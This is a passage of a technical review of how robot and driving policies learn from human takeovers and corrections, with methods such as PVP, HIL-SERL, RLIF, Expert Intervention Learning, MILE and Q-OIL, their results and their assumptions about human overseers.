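| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |

Agents crashed far less when a human supervised their training. Without supervision, even three algorithms designed to limit crashes had between 1,840 and 11,640. Part of the difference comes from shorter training, since the supervised agents drove for about a twentieth as long. Supervision did not prevent every crash, and a human driver who recorded 30,000 steps of demonstration had 39. HG-DAgger and IWR had slightly fewer crashes than PVP, but the human did more than three quarters of the driving in their runs.

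The gaps between the supervised methods are less certain. The paper gives no spread for HG-DAgger, IWR or HACO, which suggests a single run of each, and the team that invented PVP did the runs. In a second simulator, CARLA, the top methods ranked in the same order, but the gap was much smaller. After 24,000 steps, PVP completed 73% of its routes, IWR 60%, HG-DAgger 47% and HACO 40%.

Tests with parts of PVP removed help explain why it works. Without the term that spreads the labels, success in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%. Adding the simulator's own reward did not help, and success was 75.5%. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so PVP draws half of every training batch from them. Without this balance, success in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%. Making the agent choose its actions partly at random lowered success there to 20%, and participants said it was hard to react when the car suddenly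 veered towards the side of the road. The quality of a correction therefore depends partly on how predictable the agent is.

### Fifteen minutes on a real robot

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved the method from simulation to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, adds an imitation term, which trains the policy to copy the human's actions during takeovers as well as to choose high-value actions. They trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor past obstacles and people, using only colour and depth images. They also trained this robot and a four-legged one to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. Each policy started from scratch and took 2,000 steps of practice, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

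For comparison, they trained a plain copy on about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. Each figure is the share of 20 trials that succeeded.

| Test | Copy of demonstrations | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: pass a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, four-legged robot: sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

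The clearest case is the sharp turn, which nobody had demonstrated to either policy. When the person walked off sideways, the policy trained by plain copying lost sight of them and had no example of how to find them again, because a skilled operator rarely loses the target. In the supervised run, the robot did lose the target, and the operator showed it how to recover. DAgger had the same advantage with the kart. With real robots, the team compared PVP4Real only with plain copying, so these trials do not show how much the value labels add beyond imitating the takeovers.

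### Corrections for an agent with its own goal

PVP learns entirely from what the person does. HIL-SERL, the system presented in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also learns from a task reward. It trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard. A classifier uses camera images to give a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Operators train the classifier beforehand on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure.

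The system keeps two stores of experience. One begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during practice. When the operator takes over with a hand-held 3D mouse, the steps they control go into both stores, while the agent's own steps go only into the practice store. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store, so the agent trains on a correction far more often than on an ordinary step. Otherwise, a correction is treated as ordinary off-policy data. The loss has no term for imitating the human's action, and the action gains value only if success tends to follow it.

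HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each of twelve tasks, including fitting a car dashboard with two arms and assembling parts of an IKEA shelf. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for threading a timing belt over its pulleys, which took six. Operators gradually stopped intervening as the policies improved. The imitation baselines, mostly HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, succeeded about 50% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Discounting favors policies that finish sooner, whereas imitation reproduces the operator's pace.

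Luo, Xu and colleagues also trained the system without live corrections, giving it 200 demonstrations instead:

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL, demonstrations only | HIL-SERL with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections raised the final success rate on the two tasks that need continuous adjustment, but not on the flip, which is over in a moment and hard to interrupt. The team used no live corrections on another fast task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so its perfect score there is not evidence that corrections help.

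These results have not carried over to every setting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran the public HIL-SERL code on five other tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and plugging in a power cable. HIL-SERL succeeded in 0% to 17% of trials, compared with 5% to 87% for HG-DAgger and 92% to 100% for their own method. They may not have got the best out of HIL-SERL, since they were comparing it with a method they had invented. Their runs may also have been too short for HIL-SERL, as their own method needed only 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90%. Still, HIL-SERL's advantage over imitation evidently depends on the task and the set-up.

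The way an operator intervenes also affects what the robot learns. Luo, Xu and colleagues advise against long takeovers that carry the task through to success, especially early in training, because a robot that always gets help from a certain state learns to overestimate how good that state is. The operators found that short, specific corrections worked better, with the robot left to explore in between.

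### How π∗0.6 uses corrections

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses corrections with a much larger kind of model, π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train it in rounds. The robot attempts a task many times, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each of the robot's own actions is then labelled "Advantage: positive" if it improved the predicted outcome by more than a set threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if not. The model trains on all the actions with their text labels, and when it runs the task it receives the positive label as part of its input.

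The expert's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable because they assume that experts always provide good corrective actions. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

With the full method, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on the hardest tasks it completed more than twice as many attempts per hour as before it practised. It is unclear how much of this came from the corrections, because no experiment in the main paper trains the same task with and without them. The robot doubled its output at assembling cardboard boxes after two rounds, each combining 600 autonomous attempts with 360 that included takeovers. It also increased its output at folding T-shirts and shorts by 50% after practising without any corrections, but the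 tasks differ too much for a comparison.

Amin and colleagues use human corrections to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past points where it would otherwise be stuck, and they leave refinement to the robot's own practice. They write that interrupting a running robot is disruptive, and that even experts cannot keep the quality of their interventions consistent or improve subtle things such as overall speed.

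### Faults in the correction

A method that copies a correction also copies its faults. HG-DAgger copies the correction directly, PVP assigns +1 to whatever the person did, and π∗0.6 labels it positive. The input device alone can introduce a fault. Peng, Mo and colleagues noticed that people steering with a gamepad tend to push the stick to its limits. HACO, which doesn't bound its values, reinforced these extreme movements and never reached its destination in the gamepad tests, though it succeeded 35.5% of the time when trained with a steering wheel. PVP's fixed targets of +1 and −1 seem to have protected it from this problem, with success rates of 92% and 81%.

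Peng, Mo and colleagues state that PVP assumes the human always demonstrates desired actions. Their analysis of imperfect humans covers only what happens during training. If the passenger lets an unacceptable action through at 1% of steps, acts unacceptably 2% of the time when driving, and drives 37% of the time, the chance that any given step is unacceptable is at most 1% + 0.37 × 2%, or about 1.7%. The 2% is multiplied by 0.37 because it applies only while the passenger is driving. The bound leaves out the longer-term effect of the agent learning from the bad driving as if it were good.

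An experiment by Luo, Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much a constant pull towards human actions can hurt performance. Their method learns the range of actions people use in each situation. It pushes the policy back towards that range when the policy leaves it, but within the range only estimated value guides the policy. On a task in which a robot routes two flexible cables into slots, they compared this method with a version that also pulled the policy constantly towards a human-derived action. After about 70 minutes, the policy without the pull succeeded 90% of the time and the policy with it 45%. They ran each version only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On another task, fitting a gear, removing even the range limit raised success from 95% to 100%.

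Staying close to a human's imperfect examples can still help, especially when the learner cannot yet do the task at all. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested an older algorithm, DAPG, which pulls the policy towards 200 demonstrations. It succeeded less often than HIL-SERL trained on the same number of demonstrations and no corrections, both at inserting the memory card (8% against 48%) and at flipping the object (72% against 100%). But on the dashboard task, DAPG succeeded 18% of the time, while HIL-SERL without corrections never did.

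HIL-SERL is the least exposed to bad corrections, because its task reward can show when a human's action failed to help. This requires a reward that measures success, which is hard to write for something like considerate driving. RLIF, an earlier method, needs neither a task reward nor a good correction, because it penalizes the behaviour that made the person step in.

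## Can the moment of intervention serve as the reward?

Suppose the passenger at the zebra crossing notices the pedestrian late and slams on the brakes, stopping the car in time. A method that copies takeovers will teach the car to brake hard a few metres short of a pedestrian, when it would be better to learn to slow down earlier. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar safety driver to illustrate that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, many passengers who would drive the car badly can still tell that it is going too fast.

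If that is right, the timing of a takeover may be the most useful information it provides, and the agent should learn to avoid the situations that make people step in. The simplest version of this idea uses only the fact that someone switched off autonomous control.

### Predicting disengagements

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) taught a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person walked nearby with a remote control and disengaged the autonomy whenever the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then steered it back onto the pavement and switched the autonomy on again. Developers of self-driving machines already log such disengagements, mostly to count failures and find bugs, but Kahn and colleagues used them as training data.

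A single disengagement doesn't identify the action that caused it, so LaND compares many of them. Its log covered 17.4 km of pavement, with an entry every half metre and 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. A network trained on this log takes the current camera image and a sequence of future steering commands, and predicts the probability of disengagement at each point in the sequence. Most entries in the log aren't disengagements, so half of every training batch came from sequences that end in one.

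When the robot drives, it searches through thousands of possible steering sequences for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ d̂ + α Σ (a − g)²

Here d̂ is the predicted probability of disengagement at each step, a is the steering command, g is the direction towards the goal, and α is the weight on reaching the goal. The robot carries out the first command of the best sequence and then plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero, which left avoiding disengagement as the only objective. The robot controlled only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagement by standing still.

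On 2.3 km of pavement that was not in the log, LaND averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning. Kahn and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning algorithm on the same log, with a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, and it averaged 2.0 metres.

That last figure probably reflects the set-up more than the reward, since RLIF later succeeded with almost the same reward. The algorithm learned from a log that the other methods had helped to collect, and off-policy learning with a neural network can be unstable. Kahn and colleagues also had to assemble the algorithm from other people's code, and they acknowledge that they could not replicate the rival methods perfectly.

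LaND improved with more data. On another 1.3 km of pavement it averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements, and after further training on the data from that run it averaged 218.3 metres. Both measurements come from the same stretch, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with the route.

### Three constraints from one takeover

LaND makes no attempt to imitate how the person steered the robot back. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use the correction as well as its timing. They train a function Q(s, a) that is a cost, so low values are good and the car picks the action with the lowest one. This Q does not forecast future reward. It only has to separate acceptable actions from bad ones at a threshold B, and each part of a supervised run places a constraint on it:

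- While nobody steps in, the car's actions are good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last few steps before a takeover, they are bad: Q(s, a) > B.
- During the takeover, the person's action a beats every alternative a′: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′).

The value of B is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If holding speed thirty metres from the crossing has a cost of −2 and a takeover follows, the second constraint is violated by 2, and training raises the cost towards 0.

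The first constraint is deliberately loose. It only requires the car to drive well enough, so the car can drive differently from the expert as long as the expert doesn't intervene. To learn the best action in every situation, the car would need the expert's opinion on each one.

Someone has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15, which is about three metres of travel for their model car. The car plans 15 steps ahead, so it has usually been heading for trouble for about 15 steps before it gets there.

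They also built a small example in which copying takeovers fails forever. If the learner goes left at a fork, it always ends up somewhere the expert finds unacceptable, and the expert takes over and shows the way out. HG-DAgger can learn the way out perfectly, but the expert is never in control at the fork, so HG-DAgger has no data about it and may go left every time. The second constraint marks the left turn as bad.

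The difference was subtler in a driving task, where a person supervised a one-tenth-scale car as it learned a sharp right turn. The table shows how much data each method needed before it consistently avoided collisions, and how jerkily it steered at the end of training.

| Method | Steps under expert control | Total steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 (still colliding) | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
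| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Expert Intervention Learning needed only about a minute of expert control, partly because it had very few parameters to learn. The car chose among 64 ready-made short paths, and its cost function was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, but the extra constraints in Expert Intervention Learning made the driving smoother. HG-DAgger trained only on recoveries, many of them abrupt, and the car learned to weave. Expert Intervention Learning also trained on the stretches when the expert did not intervene, which it treated as approval of steady steering. In simulation, where a program played the expert, it needed less data than HG-DAgger and performed better.

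Spencer and colleagues varied how readily their simulated expert intervened. An eager expert had to do more of the driving and kept the car out of a range of bad situations it could have learned from. A very passive expert gave the car neither warnings nor examples. The best results came from an expert between these extremes.

Their theory also covers an overseer who can only press a stop button. The car then has only the first two constraints to learn from, but with enough rounds of data it can still stay in acceptable states nearly as well as its kind of cost function allows. It would have to find out for itself what to do in place of the behavior that led to a stop.

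### A penalty for the step before

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses interventions instead of a task reward. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm then learns from the whole log, including the steps the person controlled. The agent isn't trained to copy the person, so the corrections don't have to be good.

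The −1 reward is assigned to an action that was executed, so the log contains the state that followed it. The log has no such state for the overridden actions in PVP because they were never executed.

To see what the car learns from the rule, suppose it holds its speed at 60, 50, 40 and 30 metres from the crossing, and the passenger takes over at 20 metres. The discount factor is 0.9, and we ignore anything that happens after the takeover.

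| Distance from the crossing | Reward for holding speed | Value of holding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729 |
| 50 m | 0 | 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81 |
| 40 m | 0 | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 |
| 30 m | −1 | −1 |

The passenger first touched the brake at 20 metres, but holding speed has already lost value at 60 metres. A car that slows down early enough to avoid the takeover gets 0, which is better than any of these values.

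The values in the table assume that the car holds its speed at every later step. Suppose slowing down at 30 metres would have been enough to satisfy the passenger. Once the car learns to do that, the value at 30 metres is 0 and the values further back recover, because the car can hold its speed at 60 metres and still slow down in time. Now suppose the car is going so fast at 30 metres that the passenger will step in whatever it does. Every action there is worth −1, so the blame moves back to 40 metres, or to 50 if necessary, until it reaches a point where the car could still have avoided the intervention. Expert Intervention Learning needs an engineer to set in advance how far back the blame goes, while RLIF learns this from the interventions, at least when training works.

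### RLIF's experiments

Luo, Dong and colleagues ran most of their tests with simulated overseers so that they could separate two skills that a human overseer combines, correcting the agent and judging when to step in. A simulated overseer could then be poor at the first and good at the second. One program supplied the corrections, and another estimated how good each action was. If the second program rated the correction better than the agent's action by more than a set margin, the overseer took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise with a probability of about 5%.

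In one task, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen to a target position. The scores below are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100.

| Skill of the corrector | RLIF, judged timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| about 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With the 10% corrector, RLIF did more than twice as well as HG-DAgger. It lost that advantage when the takeovers came at random, so on this task the signal came from when the corrector took over.

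In the same results, plain behavioural cloning scored 54 with no interventions, using only the 50 expert recordings that all the methods started with. The weak corrections evidently lowered HG-DAgger's score. RLIF scored 64, only ten points above behavioural cloning, and the spread between runs was about 18 points for RLIF and 14 for cloning. It's therefore hard to be sure that interventions from such a poor corrector helped.

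The case for RLIF is stronger on a simulated two-legged walker. With a corrector at about 20% of the reference level, RLIF scored 103, HG-DAgger 12 and behavioural cloning 44. Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested the same corrector with different judges deciding when to intervene. RLIF's score fell to 67 with a judge that had learned from a 60% walker, and to 34 with one that had learned from a 10% walker. So RLIF tolerates bad corrections much better than bad judgement about when to correct.

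The results on a one-legged hopping robot don't fit this pattern as well. RLIF with random timing still scored between 75 and 104, depending on the corrector. Random takeovers carry no information about which actions were bad, so the agent must have learned from something else. It may have learned from the expert recordings, which have a reward of 0 throughout the log. If the agent's own steps receive penalties at random and the recorded ones never do, the recorded behaviour will look better whatever the timing.

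Luo, Dong and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm, taking over with a 3D mouse when it seemed to be doing badly. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded in every test trial after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. On a second task, unfolding a cloth by hooking it and pulling, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, and a robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time. Cloth unfolding is a good choice of task because a reward for it would be very hard to write by hand.

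### What the theory guarantees

Luo, Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the best possible policy an RLIF policy can be. Write V for the true discounted reward that a policy collects on average. This is the reward nobody wrote down, and the agent never sees it. The person has two policies: the way they act, and the standard by which they judge the agent. Then

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min { V(best) − V(standard), V(best) − V(person) } + δε / (1 − γ)

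The left side is the loss from using the learned policy. The first term on the right is the shortfall of the person's standard or of the person's own behaviour, whichever is smaller. In the second term, δ is the person's tolerance, meaning how much worse an action must be before they object. The symbol ε is the share of states in which the learned policy chooses differently from the person or from the standard, whichever is larger. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the tolerated losses over all future steps.

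Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the standard 90 and the person's own driving 80. With δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5. The RLIF policy is therefore at most 10 + 5 = 15 worse than the best policy. The corresponding bound for DAgger, which learns only from how the person acts, has no term for the standard, so it is 20 + 5 = 25.

This only partly explains why a sharp judge makes up for poor driving. The proof assumes that the overseer would object neither to the standard nor to the person's own driving, so the learned policy ends up within δε / (1 − γ) of both. In the example, that means within 5 of 90 and within 5 of 80, so the standard and the person's driving can be at most 10 apart. A judge at full strength with a corrector at 20% doesn't fit these assumptions unless the tolerance is very large, so the walker result goes well beyond what the theorem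 covers.

The theorem also assumes that the person is more likely than not to step in when an action falls short by more than δ, and more likely than not to leave the agent alone otherwise. The bound also assumes that the agent has fully learned to avoid interventions, which a neural network trained on twenty minutes of data may not have done.

### When the timing is noisy

People's interventions don't fit that assumption very closely. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that human supervisors tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls, so the intervention reflects a stretch of fruitless behaviour more than the latest action. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between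 viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

A takeover that always comes a second late does limited harm, because RLIF propagates the penalty back to earlier actions. Inconsistent takeovers are worse, because the same action in the same state gets −1 on one run and 0 on the next. Spencer and colleagues saw this effect in a car-racing game, where the overseer program often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

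GAINS keeps the −1 reward before a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. It also learns the whole range of likely outcomes for each action, whereas an ordinary Q-value is a single average. If pushing a box towards its target sometimes leads to success and sometimes to a takeover, the average hides the risk. GAINS samples several candidate actions and picks the one whose worse outcomes are least bad. On a simulated box-arranging task, where people chose when to step in and a program made the corrections, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. RLIF also did poorly with a human operator on a task with a real USB plug, where the gripper partly hid the view. A rival team ran these tests of RLIF, but the results suggest that the original peg result needed an overseer with fairly good timing.

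When a task reward is available, the timing of interventions can play a smaller part. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm 10 for success and −2 for failure, and subtracts only 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the three steps before a takeover, counting back from it. Only the first two takeovers in each attempt count, so that repeated penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. On a simple peg task, the arm reached 100% success in 8 minutes with these penalties, but without them it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Copying the human's corrections mattered more on this task. When the team kept the penalties but removed the term that copies human actions, success after 30 minutes was only 20%.

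### A world model that predicts takeovers

A system with a task reward has also used LaND's approach of predicting the person's interventions. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a 16-joint hand to pick up objects and open drawers. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then moves the hand with a glove and the arm with a 3D mouse. The pedal therefore labels every step as human or autonomous.

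The system, WHIRL, starts from a policy that copies 15 to 30 demonstrations. That part stays fixed, and a second part learns small adjustments to its actions. Alongside them, WHIRL trains a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. Given the present state and a proposed action, it predicts the next state, the reward, the chance that the attempt ends, and the chance that the operator will be in control at the next step. The adjustments then learn to favour actions with a high score on

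r̂ − d̂ − 0.4 p̂ − u

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the chance of ending and p̂ the chance of a takeover. The last term, u, measures how far five versions of the model disagree about the next state, which is a sign that the robot is somewhere unfamiliar. This score supplements the usual aim of choosing actions with high Q-values.

Yin and colleagues keep p̂ out of the Q-values themselves because a predicted takeover reflects one operator's habits and attention as well as real danger. If it counted as a reward, it would spread back through every update and change which policy is best, and the robot might start avoiding harmless positions. RLIF carries this risk because it has no other reward, but its penalty can lower the value of actions taken many steps before an intervention. WHIRL's takeover prediction covers only the next step, about a twentieth of a second.

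Yin and colleagues compared four systems, each adding one component to the previous one. The first only copies demonstrations. The second, ResFiT, adds reinforcement learning without human help, the third adds human takeovers, and the fourth, WHIRL, adds the world model. Nobody could take over during the final tests.

| Task | Copy | With reinforcement learning | With takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
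| Pick up a cube | 67% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 63% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
| Pick and place | 43% | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| Pull a drawer | 55% | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Open drawer, place object, close | 35% | 65% | 60% | 85% |

Adding human takeovers in the usual way changed no result by more than one trial. Adding the world model raised success by 15 to 30 percentage points over the same system without it. It also reduced the operator's work, most of all on the drawer task, where the share of steps under human control late in training fell 84%, from 11.3% to 1.8%.

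The world model also improves the Q-values, so predicting takeovers may account for only part of the 15 to 30 points. On two of the tasks, Yin and colleagues kept the world model but set the weight on the takeover term, p̂, to zero, and the robot took longer to stop needing help. They tracked interventions in that test, not final success, so it doesn't show how large that part is.

The sample is also small. Each system had one training run per task, followed by 30 test trials on the first three tasks and 20 on the last two. On those last two, the advantage over the third system could still be chance (p ≈ 0.08 to 0.09). The same operator supervised every run and knew which system was running. To keep the labels comparable, the operator pressed the pedal only when the arm was about to leave its permitted space or had dropped or lost its grip on the object. WHIRL has therefore learned to predict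 one person's interventions under a strict rule, and Yin and colleagues expect that it may need recalibrating for an operator who is much more or less cautious.

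## When do people actually step in, and how good are their corrections?

People are more likely to take over when a robot has stopped making progress than when it makes a single bad move, and their corrections are often worse than their demonstrations. The clearest evidence comes from a study of eight people. Researchers tuned many earlier algorithms with a program that simulates the human overseer, because a fair comparison takes dozens of runs and supervising them all by hand is slow and expensive. But if the program steps in when people wouldn't, a method that does well with the program may do badly with people.

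### Simulated overseers

The simplest program intervenes at random, with the same probability at every step. The one that Luo, Dong and colleagues used for most of their RLIF tests reacts to a single bad action, using only the current state and action. How long a car has been drifting towards the kerb, for example, makes no difference. The researchers acknowledged that this program might not fully represent real people.

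Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, added two things that plausibly matter to a person: what they expect the robot to do next, and how much effort it takes to step in. In their example, a robot's hand moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person grabs the controls because they predict that the robot will break the jar, before it has done anything wrong. If the jar were plastic, they might not bother. The model gives the probability of an intervention as

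P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, h) − Q(s, n̂) − c )

Here h is the action the person would take, n̂ is the action they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of stepping in. The full model averages over the possibilities for both h and n̂. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is 16%. This is a probit model, which statisticians use for yes-or-no choices.

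Suppose braking at the zebra crossing is worth 3 to the passenger, holding speed is worth 1, and c is 1. A passenger who expects the car to hold its speed steps in with probability Φ(3 − 1 − 1), or 84%. One who expects it to brake steps in with probability Φ(3 − 3 − 1), or 16%. If a very stiff brake pedal raises c to 3, even the passenger who expects the car to hold its speed steps in only 16% of the time.

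### How MILE learns from steps that nobody corrected

Nobody knows the person's Q-values, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The difference between two Q-values then equals the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities, so the formula needs only a policy. One network learns the person's policy, which the robot later uses as its own. Another learns what the person expects from the robot. The two networks train together on the whole log, with equal weight on predicting when the person stepped in and on copying what they did.

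Training can also use the steps where the person doesn't intervene. If the model predicted a takeover and none came, training can reduce the error by raising the learned policy's probability of the action the person expected. This assumes less about the robot's action than copying it would, since the action only has to be good enough that stepping in wasn't worth the effort.

In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or outperformed the other methods after at most 15 supervised episodes. But the simulated overseers intervened according to MILE's own formula. The results therefore show how much MILE gains when its model of the overseer is accurate, but it is uncertain whether that model is accurate.

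The trials with people are more informative. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting from a policy that couldn't do it. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods struggled to improve. Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten participants to supervise the same task. Their model predicted the participants' interventions better than either a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always guessing that nobody would step in. They note that the model can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover, and that it assumes the person's expectations of the robot are accurate.

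### What people did in the Q-OIL study

In *Q-OIL*, people often waited before stepping in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recruited eight people who had remote-controlled robots before. Each supervised a simulated arm on three pick-and-place or assembly tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL, which combines a task reward with live corrections. This gave 24 runs and about 200,000 logged steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's actions and the people's.

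Before a takeover, the estimated value of the robot's situation had usually levelled off or fallen over several steps. The robot's last action before the takeover was about as good, compared with the best available action, as its actions at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built this into a new simulated overseer, which is likely to intervene when the change in value over a fixed window is below a threshold. A window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158 fitted people best, on a scale where success is worth 1. Because this threshold is negative, value has to fall by more than 0.158, not just stop rising, before the overseer is likely to intervene. The table shows how well each overseer predicted interventions in held-out data.

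| Simulated overseer | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| One bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Lack of progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Lack of progress was the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. According to the study's description, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding that lack of progress predicts interventions partly restates their instructions.

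Other evidence suggests that the lead-up to a correction matters. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model to use how a robot arm's motion had developed over time to predict when people would physically correct it. When only the first moments of a push were available, adding its timing helped them infer where the person wanted the arm to go. Once the person had let go, the timing added little to what they could infer from the arm's final position.

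The corrections in the *Q-OIL* study were poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues converted the value estimates into steps left to the goal. On average, a correcting action left the robot with 3.16 times as many steps as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success when the person let go than when they took over. The person's action was better than the robot's own proposal in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

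These figures depend on a trained value network, which may be less reliable in the awkward positions where people take over. The participants also used a 3D mouse and two on-screen camera views, and someone standing beside a real robot might do better. Still, the pattern held for every participant and every task.

The corrections also tended to differ from what the robot eventually learned. In the same states, the reference values were higher for the finished policy's action than for the person's. The person and the policy could both complete the tasks most of the time, so Teegavarapu and colleagues think they had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A person who can't see which solution the policy is developing may keep correcting it towards a different one.

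### Rewarding a correction without rewarding the need for it

If corrections are clumsy but usually point in a useful direction, the agent should try them without being bound to them. Q-OIL, the algorithm that came out of the study, adds a small bonus to the task reward at every step the person controls. This makes the policy more likely to try what the person did, and the task reward measures whether it was any good. Q-OIL also copies the corrections, but with a low weight. As the robot needs less help, corrected steps make up a smaller share of the training data and the bonus has less effect.

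A bonus for being rescued can encourage the car to get into situations where it needs rescuing. Suppose the car is thirty metres from the crossing and can either slow down or hold its speed. If it slows down, it reaches a state worth 1. If it holds its speed, the passenger takes over at twenty metres and brakes hard, which leads to a state worth 0.8 because of the lost time. The discount factor is 0.9, the bonus for the passenger's braking is 0.5, and there is no other reward at the first step.

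| Action | Task reward only | Bonus, one critic | Bonus, two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at 20 m | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Hold speed at 30 m | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Slow down at 30 m | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With one critic (the network that estimates Q-values), the bonus propagates back a step like any other reward, and the Q-value of holding speed rises to 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. The car now drives at the pedestrian because that makes the passenger brake. Peng, Mo and colleagues had noticed the same incentive when they considered a plain reward for human actions.

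Q-OIL avoids this by adding a second critic, the task critic, which learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which the policy follows, adds the bonus to the current step but takes the value of the next state from the task critic. Braking hard is still attractive if the car is already at twenty metres. Holding speed at thirty metres is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the car slows down.

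The bonus in the simulated experiments was 0.025, but small bonuses add up with a single critic. A takeover of twenty steps would be worth about 0.46 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Teegavarapu and colleagues used. In their tests, a single critic did worse as they raised the bonus, while the version with two critics worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The separation isn't perfect, because a neural network gives similar values to similar states, so some of the bonus can still spread between them.

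### Trials with real users

Four participants then supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Each run lasted 8,000 steps on the easier task and 12,000 on the harder one. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed fewer interventions than the rival methods. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied too many poor corrections. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within these limits.

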